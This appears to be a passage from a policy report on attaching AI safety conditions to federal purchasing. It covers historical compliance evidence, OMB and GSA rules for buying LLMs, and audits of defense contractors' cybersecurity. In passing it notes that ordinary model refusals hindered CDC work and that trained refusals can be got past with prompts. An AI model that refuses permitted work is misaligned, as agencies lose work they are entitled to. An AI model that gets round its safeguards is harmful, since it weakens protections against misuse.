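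About 13% of districts had already gone much further, with more than half of their Black pupils in desegregated schools. Most of these districts had few Black pupils, and many were small enough to save money by no longer running two sets of schools. Their school boards may have used the federal rules as political cover for a change they were already willing to make. Cascio and colleagues compare this to a 1989 suggestion by the economists Heckman and Payner that South Carolina manufacturers used new federal rules as a reason to hire Black workers they already wanted. A safety condition could similarly help managers at an AI company who want more testing but face pressure to release quickly.

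The threat to schools was more visible than the one to hospitals. By the fall of 1966, HEW had delayed or ended funds for more than 20% of the districts. But enforcement was patchy. In South Carolina, where the researchers could compare 1965 with 1966, HEW delayed money for only about 28% of the districts that seemed to have missed their targets. HEW also lacked the Black enrollment figures it needed to apply its own rules exactly. In Alabama, Governor George Wallace weakened the threat by offering state money to districts that defied the rules and lost their federal grants.

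### Court orders and school integration

A district could also comply by following a court's desegregation order, and at first this was often the easier option. In 1966 the typical district under a court order had 2.5% of its Black pupils in desegregated schools, compared with 5.6% in the typical district without one. A federal appeals court complained that many of the districts seeking refuge in court "had not moved an inch toward desegregation." An agency that accepts compliance with another standard as proof of safety could have the same problem, because developers would choose the least demanding one.

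The courts then became much stricter, partly by using HEW's guidelines. In *Green v. New Kent County* (1968), the Supreme Court drew on them when it required school boards to abolish separate Black and white schools. In 1968, 69% of pupils in the average district would have had to change schools for every school to match the district's racial makeup. By 1970 the figure was 25%.

Districts that had more money at stake in 1966 were no better integrated by this measure in 1968, 1970, 1972 or 1976, but they needed fewer lawsuits to reach the same level of integration. Each extra $100 per pupil in 1966 lowered the chance of being under a court order in 1970 by 9.6 percentage points (standard error 3.7). By 1976 the difference had shrunk to 2 points (standard error 4.3). The Nixon administration had stopped withholding funds in 1969, and by 1976 courts supervised more than half of the districts.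 *From Brown to busing* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2008) reports that the most segregationist districts had nearly caught up with others in their states by 1976, possibly because courts supervised more of them.

These results come from comparing districts with more and less money at stake, so they miss any effect the threat of losing it had on all districts alike. They also miss the influence of HEW's guidelines on the courts, which may have been the policy's largest contribution. A 1967 change in the grant formula removed the differences between states that the method relied on, so nobody could repeat the test when HEW's requirements became stricter.

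Deeper integration helped Black students. Anderson and colleagues cite one study in which desegregation reduced the dropout rate of Black students by almost three percentage points, and another in which each additional year of court-ordered desegregation raised their graduation rate by about one point. The token changes that districts made in 1966 to get the grants were probably too small to have much of this effect. Each dollar of grant money raised school spending by 46 cents in the average southern district, according to *Federal Aid and Equality of Educational Opportunity*. The added spending lowered dropout rates among white students but not among Black students.

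### Affirmative action by federal contractors

Executive Order 11246, which required affirmative action from federal contractors, is a closer parallel to an AI purchasing condition. It was also a conduct requirement, because it covered a contractor's whole workforce, including employees who did no work on the contract. Large employers had to report the race and sex of their employees to the government every year, so economists could compare contractors with other companies.

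Jonathan Leonard's *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment* (1984) compared more than 68,000 workplaces in 1974 and 1980. Black workers' share of jobs grew faster at government contractors than at other companies. Leonard also found that government compliance reviews had an effect beyond that of contractor status. This fits the experience with hospitals, where signed promises achieved little until inspectors arrived.

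Companies that seek federal contracts may differ from those that don't, however, and data from only two points in time can't rule this out. Later studies followed the same employers as they gained and lost contracts. Fidan Kurtulus (2016), in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*, used reports from more than 100,000 large firms between 1973 and 2003. Black and Native American workers gained the most. Much of the increase came within four years of a firm becoming a contractor, and it persisted after the firm stopped being one. The gap between contractors and other firms grew fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s, and much more slowly after that.

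*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, by Conrad Miller (2017), examined what happens when the obligation ends. In the five years after a workplace first came under the order, the Black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, or about eight people in a workforce of 1,000. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the order stopped applying to the workplace. Miller argues that the order pushed employers to find better ways of screening applicants, which they had little reason to abandon later.

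Something else about these companies may have been driving the rise in the Black share all along, which would explain why it continues after the condition ends. The timing counts against this, since the increase followed the start of regulation, but a company that wins its first federal contract may also be expanding or changing its management.

Comparing contractors with other companies can also exaggerate the total gain. If a contractor hires a Black worker who would otherwise have joined a competitor without federal contracts, the Black share of the contractor's workforce rises and the competitor's falls. The gap between them widens even though no more Black workers have jobs. The worker may still have gotten a better job, but the annual reports don't include wages.

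The contractor results are more encouraging than some of the wider research on discrimination. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Valfort, which concluded that punishing employers who discriminate isn't very effective because it leaves their biases in place. Besides banning discrimination, the executive order required larger contractors to write plans and set hiring goals, which may be why it changed how some of them recruited.

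### Applying the results to a few AI companies

In all three settings, at least some recipients changed the behavior that the government checked. The benefit depended on how closely that behavior matched the purpose of the condition. Hiring more Black workers was close to the purpose of the contractor order. But moving 3% of a district's Black pupils into desegregated schools did little to end segregation, and a hospital could assign its rooms fairly while Black infants continued to die at much higher rates than white ones. An AI developer that must run a safety test will probably run it, but whether this makes the public safer depends on whether the test finds real dangers and the developer acts on the results.

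AI safety also lacks an outcome that researchers can easily count. Infant deaths were common enough in the 1960s to compare across counties, but the theft of a frontier model or an AI-assisted biological attack would be so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence that a condition worked. Evaluators would have to rely on intermediate measures, such as how many serious flaws outside testers find or how long a developer takes to fix them.

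Another obstacle is that only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas these studies used hundreds of counties and districts or tens of thousands of employers. The companies also watch each other closely and respond to the same news, laws and customers, so a developer not subject to the condition would be a poor comparison for one that is. An agency could learn more by recording each developer's practices before the condition starts and by introducing requirements for different products at different times. It would still have only case studies, in which a change of leadership at one company could affect its practices more than the contract does.

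The amounts of money are also very different. Federal sales are around 1% of Anthropic's revenue, and in the school study, a grant worth 1% of the average budget would have moved only about 1.4% of districts beyond token desegregation. This suggests that small sums have little effect on a company that strongly objects to a condition. The 1.4% figure isn't a forecast for AI, though, because many white southerners bitterly opposed integration, whereas leading developers already do some safety testing.

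The finding that contractors kept their new hiring practices is the most hopeful one for a safety condition, because a new President can quickly revoke an order. Some safety measures resemble Miller's screening methods in that most of the cost comes at the start. A developer that has built secure storage for its models or hired a testing team might well keep them after the requirement ends. Delaying each release for a month of tests costs the company money every time, so that practice would be much easier to drop.

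## What the federal AI purchasing rules require

The federal rules for buying AI come mainly from two offices. OMB, the White House budget office, issues memoranda that bind agencies but not companies, so a memo affects a developer only when an agency puts the memo's terms into a contract. GSA, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, writes standard clauses that bind any company that signs them. In October 2026 it put a clause into effect for large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

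### The 2024 memoranda and their replacements

In March 2024 the Biden administration issued M-24-10, a memo on how agencies use AI. Most of its requirements applied to systems that could affect people's rights or safety, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit. By December 1, 2024, agencies had to assess the likely impact of each such system, test it in realistic conditions, arrange an independent evaluation and monitor it in use. If a system affected people's rights, the agency also had to check for discrimination and, where feasible, let people choose to deal with a human instead. An agency that couldn't meet these requirements had to stop using the system unless it got a waiver or an extension.

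These requirements governed how agencies used AI, although agencies often needed the vendor's help to meet them. M-24-10 came closest to addressing concerns about frontier models in a passage on buying generative AI. It encouraged agencies to require adequate testing and safeguards, and to ask for the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The passage specifically mentioned "dual-use foundation models", the administration's term for powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. But agencies could ignore this advice, which covered only the models they bought.

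A second memo, M-24-18, followed in September 2024 and covered purchasing, including vendors' documentation, rights to data, reports of serious incidents and the danger of depending on a single supplier. Its terms applied to solicitations (invitations to bid) issued from March 23, 2025. By then President Trump had ordered OMB to revise both memos, and the replacements came out on April 3, after M-24-18 had governed new solicitations for eleven days.

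The replacements, M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing, kept much of the earlier system. Agencies still need a chief AI officer and a public inventory of their AI uses. OMB replaced the two categories for rights and safety with a single one, "high-impact" AI, for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies had until April 2026 to test these systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who run them, ensure humans can intervene and offer people a way to appeal. OMB dropped the separate duties to check for discrimination and offer an opt-out, as well as the advice on red-teaming generative AI.

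M-25-22 applies to solicitations issued from October 2025 onward. It bars vendors from training commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's consent. Agencies must also guard against lock-in to one vendor and should favor AI made in the United States.

All four memos exempt national security systems, a legal category covering computer systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons, but not for routine administration such as payroll. The Defense Department therefore has to follow the memos when it buys software for its personnel office, but not when it buys a model to plan operations. Much of frontier developers' military work falls outside these rules.

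The two purchasing memos also exempt common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors and map software, so agencies don't have to analyze every program with a spelling checker. The exemption became harder to justify once office software began to include assistants that can read a whole case file and draft a decision.

### The two "unbiased AI" principles

OMB's next memo came from a dispute over political bias. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. On December 11, 2025, OMB director Russell Vought explained how to apply them in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04).

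The first principle, "truth-seeking," requires LLMs to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality," requires them to be nonpartisan and not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas." Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

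Both are product requirements because they concern the answers given by the model an agency buys. They also affect how the developer trains that model, which other customers may use too.

The memo covers any LLM an agency buys, whatever the intended use. It exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. Agencies don't have to apply the terms to a model they download under a free open-source license, but they should check it against the principles before using it.

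### What vendors have to disclose

To judge whether a model complies, an agency must ask every LLM vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product
- a model, system or data card, a document that often summarizes the training process, known risks and test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

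Large developers already publish most of this. The memo describes what cards usually contain but doesn't require any particular test, so a card with no safety tests would apparently satisfy the request.

An agency that wants more assurance, for example about a chatbot that will talk to the public, can ask for "enhanced" transparency. It can request the hidden instructions for how the model handles contested questions, the types of output that safety filters block, and the vendor's bias tests and testing methods. It can also ask about training done abroad and changes the developer made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. As written, this includes American states, so a developer might have to list changes it made to comply with California's rules as well as the European Union's.

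The answers to these questions reveal a good deal about how a company builds its models, but Vought limited the questions to actions "directly relevant" to the two principles. An agency can't use them to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. However, a footnote allows an agency to use the disclosures to compare bids more broadly if it announces its criteria in the solicitation. It could, for instance, give a better score to a developer whose model card reports thorough tests for dangerous abilities.

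Vought also advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so if the government collected them, it would give thieves a new target. An agency can learn most of what it needs about bias by asking the model questions. Some safety tests need deeper access, such as those that retrain a model to see what it can do once it no longer refuses, but the developer could let evaluators run them on its own computers.

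### Self-evaluation and enforcement

Merve Hickok, an AI policy researcher, objects that vendors evaluate themselves, and the memo's text supports this. All four minimum disclosures come from the vendor or from the developer whose model it resells, and the enhanced ones include bias evaluations "conducted by the vendor." Agencies don't have to repeat those tests or hire an independent evaluator. OMB had practical reasons for this, since developers know their models best and few agencies have the staff to test them. An agency that receives the full method can at least have someone check the scores, but the method is one of the enhanced disclosures, which are optional.

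Enforcement depends partly on users reporting outputs that violate the principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give employees a process for making these reports. Auditors have examined how well agencies have followed this and the earlier memos.

If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default, a finding of fault that can hurt the company's chances of winning other contracts. To support this, agencies are supposed to label the requirements as material to eligibility and payment. The label also helps the government in False Claims Act cases, though it doesn't settle whether a false statement was material. But a claim that a model is "neutral" would be very hard to prove false, because people disagree about what a neutral answer is.

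OMB required agencies to include the terms in all new solicitations and wanted them added to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending those contracts. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The executive order behind it has no expiry date, and contracts that already contain the terms would presumably keep them.

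### GSA's first draft and the ban on refusals

OMB left the exact wording of contracts to the agencies. GSA made the most ambitious attempt at that wording in March 2026, when it published a draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Much of the draft concerned data. It barred vendors from training models on government data and required them to keep that data separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ended. It also required them to report security incidents within 72 hours and use only American AI systems.

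The most disputed terms concerned what the government could do with the product. The vendor had to license its system for "any lawful Government purpose." The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the vendor or the company that supplied the AI. For example, if an agency wanted to build profiles of people from their public posts and no law prohibited this, the draft would not let the developer have its system refuse the work, even if the developer's usage policy prohibited such profiling.

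GSA limited the ban in two ways. The vendor did not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. The agency and the vendor could also agree to revise this part of the clause for a particular order, but not the section on the unbiased AI principles.

The draft's exception for retraining would have protected refusals that a model learned in training, but not separate filters that block questions or answers. Removing a trained refusal usually means changing the model's weights. A developer can switch off a filter without touching the model, so GSA could have demanded that it do so. Developers use such filters to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, partly because users can often get past trained refusals with the right prompts.

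The government has a reasonable argument for a ban on refusals. Agencies answer to Congress, inspectors general and the courts, whereas a company can rewrite its usage policy at any time. An official who relies on a model to process disaster claims needs to know that it won't stop working because the company changed its policy. Ordinary refusals can also interfere with legitimate work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with the commercial version of Claude. The Pentagon took a similar position on "any lawful use" in its dispute with Anthropic.

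The argument is weaker for safeguards that protect people outside the government. A filter can't distinguish a public health researcher from an intruder using the researcher's account. Courts often decide whether a government program is lawful only years after it starts, and there may be no law covering new uses of AI. A narrower clause could have required vendors to disclose their limits before signing and to give notice before changing them, which would have given agencies a reliable service without removing every limit.

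The draft also gave vendors seven days to report changes that weakened the system's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints." GSA evidently thought agencies had an interest in keeping some of these limits, even though it proposed to override those based on company policy.

### How GSA revised the clause

GSA gave companies until March 20 to comment. On March 19, it extended the deadline to April 3 and left the clause out of the next update to its main catalog of contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

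GSA released a new draft on June 17. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until August 3 and announced listening sessions. GSA also retitled the clause "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems." The clause now covered LLMs instead of AI in general, and its title described the goal as protecting data rather than governing AI systems as a whole.

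The June draft was easier on vendors. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it let them withhold trade secrets from the documents they had to provide and required the government to give them written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause. GSA also narrowed the license, and the Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, welcomed that change in comments summarized in PSC (2026). The law firm Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026) describes exemptions for common commercial products and for products in which the LLM is only incidental.

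Companies still objected to the flow-down terms. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these terms reached everyone in the LLM supply chain, including developers with no part in the main contract. PSC called this unworkable for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A contractor that builds a product on such a model may never have dealt with the developer and cannot make the developer sign anything. Nvidia proposed a different rule: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the entire clause.

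### The final clause

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. At the end of September it issued the final text as a class deviation, available immediately for new contracts. It became mandatory on October 19, 2026. Contracting officers can decide whether to add it to existing contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes its main terms, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026) describes its scope.

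The clause applies when the government buys an LLM, or a product with an LLM as an important feature, and the LLM receives or produces government data. GSA explicitly included document and office software with LLM features, so the exemption for everyday products is narrower than in OMB's purchasing memos. A consulting firm that uses a chatbot only for its own internal work is generally exempt.

#### Accuracy and ideology

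The ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" is gone. The contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts" to "design, train, and configure" the LLM to answer factual questions and prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The LLM must also acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

This is a more realistic standard than the executive order's principle that LLMs "shall be truthful." Every LLM makes mistakes, so a vendor that promised a truthful one would be in breach almost immediately. But the new wording makes violations harder to prove. A list of wrong answers is no longer enough, because the government has to show that the vendor didn't try hard enough to prevent them, and most of the evidence for that is in the vendor's own records.

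Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, gathered reactions to the change. The title quotes Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who also criticized HHS's contract with Anthropic. She thought the revision reflected "how unworkable" the unbiased AI requirement was, technically and as a contract term. She also pointed out that the executive order, which remained in force, limited what GSA could change. Contractors must still, on request, provide documents and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles, although the clause no longer lists them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the result a better balance but warned that an official with a political agenda could still use the accuracy duty to pressure a vendor.

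#### Government testing

The government may run automated tests of the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said she didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could label whatever they disliked as ideological and refuse to work with the vendor. The foundation and three other groups had already raised the unbiased AI principles as a main concern in comments on an earlier draft.

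"Safety" is just as undefined, which helps people who want safety conditions. An agency with the right expertise could use the clause to test whether a model gives dangerous help with pathogens or computer attacks, without a new law or presidential order. It would probably test its own version of the product, since the March draft gave access to the system "as deployed and configured for government users." The results could still apply more widely, because a government version that refuses fewer requests than the public one may show more clearly what their shared underlying model can do.

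Agencies don't have to run any of these tests, however, and the clause sets no score that a model must reach. The March draft would also let the government keep its test questions and methods secret. Secrecy stops developers from training a model to pass, but makes it hard for a vendor to show that a test was flawed. That difficulty matters more for tests of ideology than for tests of computer security.

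The revisions expanded the government's power to act on the results. The June draft let an agency suspend use of an LLM until the vendor had dealt with the model's performance problems, while the current version lets it suspend use "at any time." An agency could use this power to stop using a model that failed a safety test, or to punish a company whose model gives politically unwelcome answers.

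#### Notices after a change or violation

The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that substantially weakens the LLM's guardrails, increases bias or makes its answers less accurate. If a developer loosened a filter to reduce false alarms and the model started giving more detailed answers about explosives, the agency would learn of it within about a week, provided the contractor considered the change material. The agency would have no say in the developer's decision, but it could suspend use or run its own tests.

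The contractor must also notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. This requirement is narrower than the incident reporting that AI safety advocates usually want. If a criminal used the public version of the model to attack a hospital's computers, the developer would not necessarily have violated its government contract, so it might have nothing to report.

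#### Subcontractors and company policies

GSA largely adopted Nvidia's suggestion about flow-down. The duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data and that design, develop, deploy or operate the AI. The main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them, instead of the "due diligence" that the June draft required. The contractor must also be able to show its compliance through documents and statements from those subcontractors, which is another form of self-attestation.

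The clause's definition of a subcontractor makes sense if the aim is to protect data, but it can leave out the company that trained the model. Suppose a cloud provider runs a frontier model on its own servers and the developer never sees the agency's data. The provider has to follow the clause, but the developer appears to fall outside the definition, even though only the developer can change how the model is trained or test it before release.

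The clause also contains terms on foreign ownership and control. Contractors don't have to pass these down for fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. The exception doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the weights.

Neither Will's nor Wiley's account of the final terms includes the bar on policy-based refusals. But GSA kept a rule that the clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service. For example, the clause would override a usage policy that prohibits the government's tests. A policy against using the model for surveillance would conflict with the clause only if the clause gave the agency a right to that use.

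Finally, GSA limited what a contractor can owe for removing its system after a termination for cause. The cap is 25% of the value of the affected order, so on a $2 million order the contractor would owe at most $500,000. If an agency's order consisted only of Gemini at Google's promotional price of $0.47, the cap would be about 12 cents.

### Which duties reach the developer's wider conduct

The table sorts the main duties by what they regulate. For comparison, it also includes M-24-10, which OMB has replaced, and GSA's March draft, which never took effect.

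| Duty | Source | Type | Effect on models the government doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for red-teaming results on generative AI (encouraged only) | M-24-10 | Product | Only through a shared underlying model |
| Test high-impact systems, assess their impact and monitor them | M-25-21 | Use | None |
| Keep human oversight and offer appeals | M-25-21 | Use | None |
| Don't train commercial models on agency data without consent | M-25-22 | Product | Limits the data available for training them |
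| Supply truthful, ideologically neutral LLMs | M-26-04 | Product | Only through shared training |
| Provide a usage policy, model card, user guides and feedback channel | M-26-04 | Product | None |
| Disclose training methods, filters and bias tests (if the agency asks) | M-26-04 | Product | Reveals practices but doesn't change them |
| Let agency staff report biased outputs | M-26-04 | Use | None |
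| Allow any lawful use, without refusals based on company policy | GSA's March draft | Product | None |
| Make reasonable efforts to train for accuracy | GSA's final clause | Product | Only through shared training |
| Accept government testing, including for safety | GSA's final clause | Product | Possible, if the developer fixes a shared flaw |
| Report weaker guardrails within seven days | GSA's final clause | Product | None |
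| Report material violations within 72 hours | GSA's final clause | Product | None |
| Vet subcontractors and pass the duties on to them | GSA's final clause | Product | None |

None of these rules is a full conduct requirement. The restriction on training with agency data also limits what a developer does outside the contract, but its purpose is to protect the agency's information. No rule in the table requires a company to test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities or delay releasing one that fails. The security duties in GSA's March draft concerned the government's data, and no term expressly required a developer to protect its own model weights from theft.

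The duty to train for accuracy comes closest. A developer could try to meet it by changing only the instructions given to the government's version, but the clause also mentions design and training. If the company improves the shared model so that it admits uncertainty more often, every customer benefits. GSA could add a safety duty in the same form, such as making reasonable efforts to train the LLM not to help with biological weapons. This would still be a product requirement, so it would avoid most of the legal difficulties of regulating models that the government doesn't buy.

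The rules also show how a government can get information about a company's conduct without controlling that conduct. M-26-04 lets agencies ask how a developer trained a model, what it filters and how it tested for bias. OMB could add questions about dangerous abilities, protection of weights and serious incidents. A developer would have to answer or risk losing the sale, and a false answer could expose it to a lawsuit. But the answers would change the developer's behavior only if agencies were willing to buy from someone else.

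### Changes since October

GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, in an update scheduled for November 6. In early October, it had not set dates for the formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comments. By early December, it did not appear to have proposed a rule. The deviation remains GSA's policy until the agency finishes that process or withdraws the clause.

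The Pentagon has also started to apply the unbiased AI principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported on October 23 that the department's contracting policy office had sent its purchasing officials a memo supporting "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." OMB had exempted national security systems from these requirements but encouraged agencies to apply them there anyway. Proposals to make safety reviews a condition of federal AI contracts would go further than any current rule.

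## What audits and interviews show about compliance

GSA's AI clause relies mainly on contractors to notice and report their own violations. The Pentagon has relied on contractors in a similar way for cybersecurity since 2016, and auditors have visited some of them to see what they did after signing their contracts.

### Defense contractors' claims about their own security

The cybersecurity condition covers "controlled unclassified information," government material that is sensitive but not secret, such as some technical data on weapons. A contractor that keeps this information on its own network must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These requirements range from strong passwords and virus scans to physical security, and apply only to the computers that hold the government's information. A contract term requiring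 a frontier developer to protect its model weights would work similarly, except that the weights belong to the developer.

In 2018 the defense secretary asked the department's inspector general to check whether contractors were protecting controlled unclassified information. DoD OIG's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) began with a sample of 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen had expired contracts or kept no such information on their own networks. The auditors tested the other nine and found weaknesses at all of them. DoD OIG's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) tested ten academic and research contractors.

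| Weakness | 2019 audit (9 tested) | 2022 audit (10 tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not enforce strong passwords or a second proof of identity at login | At least 7 | 4 |
| Did not fix known vulnerabilities promptly | 6 | 3 |
| Did not protect data on removable media such as USB drives | 6 | 5 |
| Lacked adequate physical security | 2 | 2 |

Some contractors had decided for themselves that a requirement was too burdensome or unnecessary. One company's contract called for a second proof of identity, but a system administrator there told the 2019 auditors that requiring one caused financial hardship for small businesses. An official at another company thought the building was secure enough to make a second proof unnecessary.

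DoD OIG's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) reviewed five audits covering 29 contractors. In all five, officials had no process for verifying compliance. The Pentagon's purchasing offices had not checked contractors' security before awarding contracts, and they often didn't know which companies held sensitive information. In one case, a contractor and the agency supervising it left classified information on a commercial cloud service and a webmail server for almost two years. By October 2023, 24 of the 116 recommendations were still open, some after four years. The Pentagon's contracting director had refused to order checks on older contracts after the 2022 audit, citing the cost and paperwork.

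These audits can't show what share of all contractors broke the rules. The 2019 auditors did not choose their sample at random, and even in a random sample, seven failures out of nine would be consistent with a true failure rate from 40% to 97%. The auditors also tested only selected requirements, so a contractor that passed those could still have failed others.

The 2019 audit shows how rare inspections were, since it covered only about one in 1,300 of the larger contractors. If that were a developer's only chance of getting caught, the $30 million safety condition in the earlier example would need a penalty of about $40 billion to make cheating unprofitable. In practice, a company also has to worry that its own employees might report it.

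### False Claims Act settlements

In October 2021 the Justice Department started an initiative to use the False Claims Act against contractors that lie about cybersecurity. By then the Pentagon required many contractors to file a score for their compliance with the NIST standard. A perfect score is 110, and a company loses points for each requirement it misses, down to −203.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in March 2025 to settle the case.

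Two months later, Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought the business involved, agreed to pay $8.4 million. The government alleged that Raytheon had used a noncompliant computer system for work on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in October 2024 over allegations involving 15 contracts with the Pentagon and NASA.

Whistleblowers started all three cases. Raytheon's was a former director of engineering, and Penn State's had been chief information officer at one of its laboratories. People in such jobs can see problems that a visiting inspector might miss. A frontier developer's security and testing staff would be in a similar position.

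But settlements reveal only violations that someone knew about and was willing to report. They usually leave the allegations unproven, and the amounts can be small for a large company. The $8.4 million settlement was roughly 0.01% of the 2024 sales of Raytheon's parent, which were about $80 billion, though a trial could have cost the company more.

### Outside certification and its suspension

Congress told the Pentagon in December 2019 to develop a consistent way of checking contractors' security. The result was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon simplified after small companies complained about its complexity and cost. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes three levels:

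- At Level 1, companies with basic contract information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements.
- At Level 2, companies with controlled unclassified information must meet all 110 requirements. Some assess themselves, but those with defense-related information need an assessment by an accredited private firm every three years.
- At Level 3, which covers the most critical information, government inspectors check 24 further requirements.

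The Pentagon agency that manages contracts, DCMA (2020), rates a contractor's self-assessment as "basic," a review of its documents as "medium" confidence and an over-the-shoulder inspection as "high" confidence. For example, an inspector who watches someone repeatedly fail to log in can see whether the account locks as described in the documents.

The first phase of CMMC, which began on November 10, 2025, relied on self-assessment. The second phase was supposed to bring in private assessors a year later, but there were far too few of them. ExecutiveGov estimated that about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported only around 100 assessors. If those are firms, each would need to complete about 267 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. GAO found that the Pentagon had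 no documented plan for a shortage. Officials said they could grant waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the program.

The vetting of assessors also had gaps. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) reviewed 11 authorized firms and found that the private body that approves assessors had not adequately verified that any of them had both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead. For four firms, the body had not confirmed that the quality control lead was certified. The Pentagon therefore couldn't be sure that the firms were qualified, though these findings don't prove that they did poor work.

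On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second and all later phases of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program. The Pentagon's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defense work. The security requirements remain in force, and the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and some government inspections. A memo told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside or Level 3 assessments from solicitations and contracts, according to Cohen Seglias' *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

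Cost estimates vary widely. The Pentagon predicted $4,042 for the cheapest self-assessment and $117,768 for the most expensive outside assessment. The Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small firm about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). That estimate may include security improvements the firm's contract already required, in which case much of it is the cost of meeting the requirements rather than proving compliance.

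SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 contractors and others answered the Pentagon's request for comments, and over half supported the pause. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked for more flexible requirements and more help from the Pentagon's experts (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026). But Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon information chief, argued against loosening the standard (Arrington, *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, 2026). In late October the Pentagon's task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps for the program, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

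### What contractors say about their scores

Defense contractors' ratings of their own security have improved. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 302 companies, in which the average self-assessed score was 51 out of 110, up from 33 the year before. But the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. Contractors may have become more realistic as outside assessments approached. Only 1% felt completely prepared for certification, though 90% supported a legal minimum standard.

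A second survey, of 273 contractors just after the suspension, seems to contradict the first. In it, 96% were confident that their score would survive a review, though only 60% had a current score on file (SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors*). The two surveys probably used different definitions of confidence. Both came from companies that sell compliance products or services, CyberSheath and Kiteworks, which benefit when contractors worry about their security.

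Results from outside assessments are more informative. MeriTalk reports that 63% of the assessed contractors in its survey passed on the first attempt, and nearly all had hired outside help to prepare. More than a third did not pass at first, even though companies that sought certification before the deadline were probably better prepared than most. An unsuccessful assessment can still improve security if the company fixes the problems and tries again.

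### Laboratory safety and synthetic DNA

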